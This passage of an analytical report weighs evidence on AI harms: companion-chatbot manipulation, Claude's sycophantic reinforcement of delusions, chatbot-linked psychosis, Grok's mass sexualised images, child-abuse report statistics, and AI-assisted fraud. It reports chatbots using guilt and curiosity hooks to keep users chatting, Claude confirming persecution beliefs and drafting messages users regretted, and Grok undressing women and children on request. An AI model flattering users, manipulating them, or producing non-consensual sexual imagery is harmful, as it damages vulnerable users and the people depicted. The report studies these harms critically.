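Intent is hard to establish here as well. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and the researchers chose popular ones at random. If someone has written a character as a possessive boyfriend, grabbing the user's arm may be part of the role. The company may not have asked for that reply, though it could probably have foreseen it.

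De Freitas and colleagues tested these tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. The other tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained much of the extra chatting. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

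The tactics delay people, but a single extra minute does little harm. The experiment can't show how the tactics affect a lonely person who encounters them every night for a year.

### Distorted judgement in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed Anthropic's own logs of 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without having staff read them.

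The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In "reality distortion", Claude supports a false belief, for example by telling a frightened user that a government plot against him is real. In "value judgement distortion", the user leaves moral questions to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In "action distortion", the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, for example by sending a break-up text exactly as Claude wrote it.

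A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation's potential for each distortion, from none to severe. Anthropic gives the rates of severe ratings as "1 in" figures, which are easier to compare as numbers per million conversations.

| Potential distortion | Severe | Severe, per million | Moderate or severe, per million |
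|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 760 | 4,800 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | 480 | 5,300 |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 170 | 8,800 |

The exact rate of severe reality distortion is 0.076%, or 760 per million conversations. The rows can't be added together because one conversation may appear in more than one of them.

The results for the week depend heavily on whether moderate cases are counted along with severe ones. Action distortion is the rarest of the three at the severe level, but it becomes the most common when moderate cases are included, with about fifty times as many conversations.

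The rate also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Since software makes up about 40% of Claude.ai's use, the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone asking for marriage advice.

Claude most often distorted reality by flattering users and agreeing with them, and it rarely invented things outright. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' stories became more elaborate as the conversations went on.

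Most of these cases can be called misleading rather than manipulative because nothing in the study shows Claude pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic gives a weaker reason, that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for Claude's verdict and usually accept it. People who visit a fortune-teller also ask to hear their future, and the fortune-teller may still be exploiting them. The distinction between misleading and manipulating may not matter much to someone who now believes that his family is spying on him.

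### From potential harm to actual harm

A severe rating means only that a conversation could distort someone's judgement, so Sharma and colleagues checked separately for signs of actual harm. They counted reality distortion when users appeared to adopt a false belief, and action distortion when users had, for instance, sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it.

A study of conversations with Claude found apparent reality distortion in 480 of every million conversations, apparent action distortion in 180, and no cases of distorted value judgements. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs that Claude had supported. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

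Sharma and colleagues call these figures a likely lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so. That is plausible if the recorded cases are real, but the researchers checked this classifier against only a handful of positive examples. The rate of 480 per million amounts to about 720 conversations in the sample, and some of those could be false alarms. A user who says "you've opened my eyes" may also have learned something true.

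The main ratings had a more thorough check. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test because there are only four levels. Someone who rated every conversation "moderate" would pass it for every answer except "none". The test also accepts "moderate" in place of "severe", a difference that changes the number of action distortion cases about fiftyfold.

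Fifty conversations are also too few to measure false alarms, which matter most when a harm is rare. Opus 4.5 found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it rated, or 1%. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes. The first filter has the opposite problem of missing real cases, but this error is probably smaller. In a test, the filter removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion.

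The rate of 760 per million conversations is therefore a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude for Claude.ai in that week. It may not hold for other chatbots, which have different users and agree with them more or less often. As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 daily cases of severe potential reality distortion, but this is not a finding about ChatGPT. The rate also counts conversations rather than people, and one deeply deluded person may have dozens of such conversations in a week.

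A single conversation cannot show a slow decline. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, while losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. Each conversation might look fairly harmless on its own.

### A rising rate and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They classified more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

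The increase began around the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. People also talked more about relationships, health and similar subjects over the year, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects as well.

The rate may also have risen because people changed what they gave feedback on. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations, of which 2,000, or 2%, are potentially distorting. The next model makes fewer simple mistakes, so 40,000 complaints about wrong answers and broken code disappear. The same 2,000 conversations are now 3.3% of the remaining 60,000. Sharma and colleagues could not rule this out, and they don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

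Users gave a thumbs up to the potentially distorting conversations more often than to the average conversation. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't reflect their own values, but this was partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify those cases. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs up more often than average, as we would expect if they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

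Developers have long used human ratings to teach models which replies people prefer, and that could reward a model for agreeing with a delusion. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make this behaviour much more or less common.

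### Delusions in psychiatric records

Hospital records can show what happens to patients after a chatbot conversation ends, which chat logs can't. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The researchers searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found these terms in the records of 126 patients. In 38 of those cases, they judged that using a chatbot might have harmed the patient's mental health. Eleven of the 38 involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

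Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, calls this "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. He also thinks that part of the rise in such notes reflects growing awareness among staff. Because the count depends on what staff ask about and record, it is too low and its upward trend is too steep.

In a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people with a psychotic illness whose notes described chatbot use that made their symptoms worse, or 1.3 per 10,000 patients. The Danish figure for delusions alone is similar, at about 2 per 10,000.

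The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measured how often staff wrote something down. Bergson and colleagues say that their result "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but OpenAI counted users and messages with possible signs of illness, whatever the cause. The hospital counted patients whose notes linked worse symptoms to a chatbot over more than three years.

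Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable. But doctors probably also ask more about a patient's recent life when psychosis first appears, and so hear about chatbot use more often.

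Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of taking psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. The researchers based these judgements on medical notes and used categories that nobody has validated clinically.

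### Case reports and lawsuits

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his chats, a chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause. But a chatbot that argues against treatment can make an illness more dangerous even when something else caused it.

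Collections of cases are a poor basis for a count. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers an expert commentary and a literature review among its cases, so its case total is not a count of patients. Another review, *Characterizing the spiral*, found that most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment or any later follow-up, and that none has established that AI caused the delusions. *The Parallel Consultation* explains that "AI psychosis" is a label for a pattern doctors have noticed, not a recognised diagnosis. Two doctors may therefore use the term for different things.

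The companies behind Character.ai and Chai have faced legal disputes, which De Freitas and colleagues connect to a wider debate about how far emotional AI should go to hold users' attention. But the number of lawsuits about self-harm doesn't measure how often chatbots worsen people's mental health, because families are much more likely to sue over a death than over less severe harm, and a settlement usually ends a case before a court decides what caused the harm.

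### Why cases need a comparison group

Psychosis and suicide long predate chatbots, and chatbots are now so common that many people who become ill will have used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use them for mental health, though some of these estimates come from surveys that covered only people who already used chatbots.

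Suppose that, in a population of one million adults, half discuss personal problems with a chatbot and 300 would develop psychosis in a year if there were no chatbots.

| If chatbots | Cases among 500,000 users | Cases among 500,000 non-users | Effect of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no effect | 150 | 150 | None |
| Raise the risk by a fifth | 180 | 150 | 30 more cases |
| Lower the risk by a fifth | 120 | 150 | 30 fewer cases |

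In every row, doctors could find at least 120 patients who had talked to a chatbot before they fell ill. Many of those patients would have told it about their strange new ideas, and some of the transcripts would look alarming. A researcher who collected only these cases couldn't tell whether chatbots had caused 30 illnesses, prevented 30 or made no difference. To tell, the researcher would also need to know how often non-users fell ill.

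Even a comparison with non-users could be misleading. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot. Psychosis would then be more common among users than non-users even if chatbots were harmless. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow people from before they became ill and see whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. Bergson and colleagues call for studies of this kind that include patients' chat logs.

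### What if chatbots help some people?

In the Danish study, the same records also included 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or for company, compared with 38 who may have suffered harm. Staff didn't ask about benefits systematically either, and patients who feel better may have less reason to mention a chatbot to a psychiatrist.

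*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that evaluations of Woebot and Wysa, two programs designed for mental health, suggest benefits for symptoms of depression and anxiety, although it calls the evidence in this field preliminary. These programs offer exercises based on established therapy, so the results may not apply to general chatbots. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to psychological or social health. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials of chatbot therapy so far and wants AI to meet the same standards as other treatments.

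If chatbots help some people, the harm they do to others is harder to count. Suppose they bring on psychosis in 30 people and prevent it in 30 others. Even a perfect comparison of users and non-users would then find no overall effect, although chatbots had made 30 people ill.

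## How many people are victims of sexual deepfakes?

A sexual deepfake leaves an image that somebody can find and count, whereas a delusion encouraged by a chatbot leaves few traces. The victim is the person shown, who did not consent to the image. Researchers have counted sexualised images on social media, reports to child-protection hotlines, and people who say in surveys that somebody has made such an image of them. Several of these counts run into the millions, but only the surveys count people rather than images or reports.

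### Three million images in eleven days

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own account there. Any user could reply to a photograph with an instruction, and Grok would publicly post an altered version. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. On January 8, X limited the feature to paying users, and the number of images dropped.

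The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between December 29 and January 8, and classified them with the help of AI. It called an image sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That described 12,995 of the images, and 101 of those appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled both numbers up to everything Grok had posted, about 4.6 million images, in a table that appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

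12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

Another random sample of 20,000 would have given slightly different results. A 95% confidence interval expresses how different. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. For a share p in a sample of n images, the interval extends this far on either side:

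margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For all sexualised images, p is 0.65 and the margin is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images, so the interval runs from 2.97 to 3.03 million. For sexualised images of children, p is 0.005 and the margin is about 4,500 images, so the interval runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The margin is about 1% of the first estimate but almost 20% of the second, because the second depends on just 101 images, each standing for 231 others.

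These intervals account only for sampling error, not for images flagged by mistake. If the tool wrongly flagged one image in 400 as a sexualised child, those mistakes alone would account for about half of the 101.

### Why the estimates differ by more than a million

Two other teams examined Grok's images in the same weeks. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's (2026) report for the research group AI Forensics, used a Google model to identify images of people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

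| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone sexualised | Women sexualised | Anyone in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

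CCDH's total exceeds the newspaper's by 1.2 million, about forty times the sampling margin. CCDH's two extra days explain little of this gap, since they added only around 0.2 million images of any kind. The newspaper's narrower definition, which covers only women, explains more. In Bouchaud's sample, 19% of the people in minimal attire did not appear to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, nearly 0.6 million of them would fall outside that definition. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how strictly each team's models classified images as sexual, and Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

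The choice of period affects the total even more. If 53% of Grok's images showed someone in minimal attire in both periods, there were about 165,000 such images in the nine days before Musk's post and 2.3 million in the nine days that began with it. Extrapolating CCDH's eleven-day count to a year would give 100 million images, but that would be just as misleading because it assumes the surge continued at the same rate after X restricted the feature.

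The figures for children are further apart. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this includes children in ordinary clothes. A manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, while CCDH's share was 0.5%. Chance can't account for the difference, because the 95% interval around 30 images goes up to only about 41, or 0.2% of the sample. At Bouchaud's rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 sexualised images of children, compared with 23,000 at CCDH's rate. CCDH used a broader definition and covered a later period, and both teams had to guess ages from pictures, which nobody can do reliably for people close to 18.

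### From images to victims

None of the three teams measured consent. CCDH's definition covers Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, and would cover a picture that a swimwear model asked Grok to make of herself. Indirect evidence suggests that consent was rare. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, nearly all of them replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person was replying to someone else's post. But as few as about a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image, and someone else's post may contain a picture of a film character rather than a real person.

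The number of people shown is also unknown. Bouchaud identified public figures in only 6% of the images and thinks most of the others showed ordinary users or minor influencers. The same person could appear many times, since several users sometimes made requests about the same photograph. The only available ratio of deepfakes to people comes from a very different source, the forum Mr. Deepfakes. At its peak in 2023, it held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven per person, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. At that ratio, 1.8 million Grok images would show about 160,000 women. If each woman appeared only twice, the images would show 900,000 women.

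A sample of public posts also misses whatever people make in private. When X tightened its rules in January, the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. People can also make deepfakes on a home computer without using a company's service. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, mostly on the site Civitai, and users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times. Of more than 2,000 models examined in detail, 96% targeted women, and some targeted Instagram users with few followers. Each downloaded copy can produce any number of images, so the downloads indicate demand but not the number of images or victims. Public posts can be hard to study too. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked a project on sexualised images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

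### What a ticked box means

In the United States, technology companies and members of the public report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The number of reports grew more than three-hundredfold in two years, though the problem itself may not have grown as much.

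But Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing investigators could act on. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) explains that the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies use differently. Some tick it for an image that AI has made, others for a text request, and others when a user uploads an existing abuse image to an AI tool. Amazon ticked it when it scanned material it planned to use for training AI models and found files that seemed to match known photographs of real victims. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

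The misunderstanding had already been public for six months. In July 2025, the New York Times gave a figure of 485,000 "A.I.-related" reports for the first half of that year, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports (78%) and OpenAI had sent 75,000, which leaves about 30,000 from all other companies.

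Pfefferkorn first took Amazon's reports to be genuine matches, but added a correction a day later because Amazon had said it deliberately set its threshold low and got many false positives. Amazon later had people review its 1,098,047 detections and confirmed 4,376 as child sexual abuse material. The other 99.6% were false alarms. By Amazon's account, none of the confirmed material was AI-generated.

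NCMEC divides the remaining reports as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise working on abuse files with AI, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and a text prompt to try to generate abuse images | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
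| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, about 70,000 short of the 400,000 left after subtracting Amazon's. Only the 7,000 clearly involve a finished AI-made image. An attempt to generate one may have failed, and a user who uploads an existing abuse photograph to an AI tool is exploiting a child who had already been abused.

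Without Amazon, reports rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2025. The true growth may be larger, because Amazon's AI service also sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those had the box ticked, other reports grew from about 36,000 to 400,000, or elevenfold. Part of the rise may come from companies searching more thoroughly. Reporting rules can also strongly affect the tip line's counts. After a 2024 law widened companies' duty to report child sex trafficking, those reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the law.

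Companies also leave the checkbox unticked for some AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated. The companies that sent them had labelled just over 11,000 that way, although the form has let them do so since October 2023. A large count of reports can therefore include many with no AI-made image and still omit AI-made images that a company failed to recognise.

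NCMEC's smallest figure is the closest to a count of victims. In 2024 and 2025, more than 275 children were identified as direct victims of AI-generated abuse material, many of them targeted by someone who knew them. This is good evidence that there were at least that many victims, but the figure also depends on how many cases the police could investigate.

### What British analysts find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, avoids the checkbox problem because its analysts assess each image. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the IWF's latest figures, which cover only images: 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all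 of 2025. The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, so the average monthly rate rose 2.8-fold.

More searching or one large collection could have contributed to the large increase in what analysts found. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that some children appear repeatedly and that creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child. The number of victims therefore can't be inferred from the number of images alone.

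Children in the UK can also contact the IWF themselves through Report Remove, a service it runs with the helpline Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to say they think an image of them is fake. They did so in 397 reports that year and in 420 during the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. They did not establish that AI had made it, because "faked" also covers ordinary photo editing. Because the option was new in 2025, some of the increase may come from children learning to use it.

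### Asking children

In February 2026, UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, reported in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The figure comes from a project it runs with Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, using samples designed to represent the whole country.

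UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (September 2026) gives results for nine countries. It asked children how often this had happened to them in the past year: "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". It counted any child who gave an answer other than "never" as a victim.

| Country | Share of children | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 502,000 |
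| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,000 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 180,000 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 96,000 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,000 |
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,300 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,300 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 200 |
| All nine | 2% on average | 1.11 million |

UNICEF calculated each number by multiplying the share of children who said yes by the country's population of that age and by the proportion who use the internet. In Brazil, roughly 30 of 1,000 children said yes, so each of them represents about 17,000 others. Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico make up 86% of the total, so the total depends mostly on the answers of about 56 children. If the surveys had used simple random samples, the 95% interval for the nine countries would be about 0.85 to 1.4 million. Household surveys usually interview people in clusters, which makes the real interval wider.

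The estimate again has sources of error besides sampling, and these make it too low. Many children will not know that an image of them exists, as UNICEF points out, and some who know will not tell an interviewer. The survey also leaves out children under 12.

Other errors make the estimate too high. A child may have heard a rumour about an image that nobody made, or may assume that a crude photomontage was made with AI. If one child in a hundred said yes by mistake or as a joke, half of the average 2% would be false, as would most of Pakistan's 1.2%. UNICEF's "at least" is too strong because the true number could be lower.

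In seven of the nine countries in the same survey, more children said that somebody had made an AI fake of them than said that somebody had shared any sexual image of them without permission. In Pakistan the shares were 1.2% and 0.1%. This could be true, since a fake requires only an ordinary photograph and its maker may never share it. Children may also find it less shameful to admit to a fake than to a real picture. But some may have misunderstood the question, and asking how they knew about the fake would have helped.

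### Asking adults

The evidence on adults is older and weaker. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 online survey by Flynn and colleagues of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 14.1% said that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake or digitally altered image of them without consent, and 11.3% said that somebody had made one.

We can't compare the 14.1% with UNICEF's 2%. The question covered every kind of digital alteration, and the interviews took place years before anyone could ask a chatbot to undress someone in a photograph, so most of these cases probably involved ordinary editing software. The 14.1% also isn't described as a figure for a single year. Men reported more victimisation than women, whereas nearly all the downloadable models in *Deepfakes on Demand* target women, so the survey may have counted many altered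 pictures that were cruel but had little in common with sexual deepfakes.

Survey estimates vary widely even for abuse that doesn't involve AI. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reviews earlier studies of adults, in which 6.8% to 18.7% had received threats to share their intimate images and 10.7% to 33.2% had been photographed or filmed without consent. The studies differed in their samples, countries and wording. Deepfakes are harder to ask about than either of these kinds of abuse because victims may never see them.

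### What the three methods support together

The number of children affected each year is probably in the hundreds of thousands at least. This estimate relies mainly on the UNICEF survey. If half of the survey's positive answers were wrong, and no victims stayed silent, there would still be more than half a million victims in nine countries, which don't include the United States, India or anywhere in western Europe. The number would fall below 100,000 only if more than nine in ten of the positive answers were wrong.

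The few hundred cases on record at Report Remove and among NCMEC's identified victims are compatible with this. UNICEF found that children reported fewer than 1% of cases of other online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%. If they report AI fakes at the same rate, half a million victims would make fewer than 5,000 reports, spread across nine countries.

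There is no comparable estimate for adults. The Grok images are strong evidence that many women were affected within days. Tens of thousands seems a cautious guess, since 1.8 million images would average more than 18 per woman if fewer than 100,000 women were affected. But that guess assumes that most of the images showed real women who had not consented to them, which nobody checked.

The evidence that sexual deepfakes are increasing is better than the evidence for any total number of victims. Confirmed images at the IWF, children's reports and NCMEC's figures without Amazon all rose, although each depends partly on how hard people look for cases. The jump in Grok's output doesn't have that weakness, because the same analytics company counted the posts before and after. They increased fourteenfold once people had both a free tool and a celebrity's example. UNICEF's interviewers finished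 in 2025, so their estimate includes almost none of the children in Grok's pictures.

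## How much fraud and hacking is done with AI?

AI clearly made the images that Grok posted, but its role in fraud and hacking is harder to establish. A bank transfer from a fraud or files missing after a hack don't show what software the criminals used. Police can add up the losses that victims report, but they usually have to guess whether AI played a part, because offenders hide their methods and victims often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one.

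### What the FBI's complaints record

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the American public. Its 2025 figures are the first to count AI-related complaints separately. According to the news site PPC Land, the center received 1,008,597 complaints that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

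The AI figure depends on victims mentioning AI, so it misses anyone who never noticed a cloned voice or doesn't yet know about the fraud. The security company Fortra cites an FBI figure that 78% of the fraud victims the bureau contacted in 2025 were unaware of the fraud. The bureau presumably looks for people who are still being deceived, so the share among all victims is probably lower.

Some complaints may also mention AI when the criminals used none. Fraudsters advertise "AI-powered" trading schemes, and someone who lost savings in one would naturally mention AI, even if the scheme consisted only of a web page and a bank account.

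iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its AI figures could be too low. It also describes $632 million of investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", although a victim's mention of AI does not confirm that AI was used.

The average loss in a complaint that mentions AI is almost twice the average for all complaints. The FBI's figures for investment fraud, which Mengesha and colleagues collected for one of their case studies, suggest a more ordinary explanation than AI making fraud twice as profitable.

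| 2025 complaints | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| All that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| Investment fraud | 73,000 | $8.65 billion | $118,000 |
| Investment fraud that mentions AI | 4,400 | $632 million | $144,000 |
| Everything else | 936,000 | $12.2 billion | $13,100 |
| Everything else that mentions AI | 18,000 | $261 million | $14,500 |

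Complaints that mention AI involve higher average losses than complaints overall. About two-thirds of the difference arises because investment fraud, which costs victims far more than other online crime, makes up 20% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Within each type of crime, losses are only 11% to 21% higher when the complaint mentions AI, perhaps because people who lost more looked harder into what happened to them.

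The AI share of investment fraud could be 6% or 85%, depending on which evidence one accepts. About 6% of investment fraud complaints mention AI. But 85% concern cryptocurrency schemes in which fraudsters befriend their victims over weeks or months, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the FBI associates this type of fraud with AI-generated media. The corresponding losses are $632 million and $7.28 billion. The lower figure leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI, and the higher one is right only if every gang running these schemes used it.

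There is no trend yet, because 2025 is the first year with an AI figure. If next year's figure is higher, part of the increase will be because more victims have learned to suspect AI.

### A fraud where AI use was proved

In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call. The people on the call looked and sounded like the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

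Proof was possible because the victim was a firm that could ask its real executives whether they had been on the call, and because a talented mimic can copy a voice but not several colleagues' faces on video. The case also passes the stricter test of attribution, since it is hard to see how the fraudsters could have staged that meeting without AI.

A pensioner who gets a phone call from a "grandson" can check with the real one and learn that somebody impersonated him, but not whether the caller used AI. Unless somebody recorded the call, there is no audio to analyse.

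### How much malicious email AI writes

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of emails caught by the security company Barracuda. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) They estimate that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the "business email compromise" attacks, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

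Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) bases its estimates on the most precise of three detectors of AI-written text. No one can be certain who wrote any particular email, so to measure false alarms, the team assumed that humans had written the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share of those emails that a detector labels as AI-written is its false alarm rate. The team also ran the detectors on emails it had generated with AI, to see how many they missed.

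False alarms matter much less here than they did for OpenAI's count of suicidal users, because AI-written spam is common. Suppose the detector flagged 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise emails, and that it catches 90% of AI-written emails. The corrected shares are 56% and 15% if it wrongly flags 1% of human-written emails, and 54% and 11% if it wrongly flags 5%.

I worry more about what the detector was tested on. People's writing may have changed since 2022, partly because they now read so much AI text, and testing the detector on emails from 2021 can't show whether it mistakes this newer style for AI text. Spammers may also use models or editing tricks that the team's test emails didn't include, which could cause the detector to miss AI-written spam. The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps emails get past the filter, the true share is higher.

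The share of spam attributed to AI also depends on whether we count messages or spammers. Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use AI to produce many versions of the same message. A thousand AI-written variants from one spammer count as a thousand messages, so half of all spam could be AI-written even if far fewer than half of spammers use AI.

*SoK* (2025), a study of AI-written phishing, cites a much higher figure from the security company KnowBe4, which reported that 82% of phishing emails involve LLMs. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, so they overlap with both of Hao's categories but match neither. Readers would want to know how often KnowBe4's method labels human writing as AI before relying on the 82%.

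None of these percentages measures how much extra harm AI does. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes, and haven't changed their strategies. Most of that spam would probably still arrive without AI.

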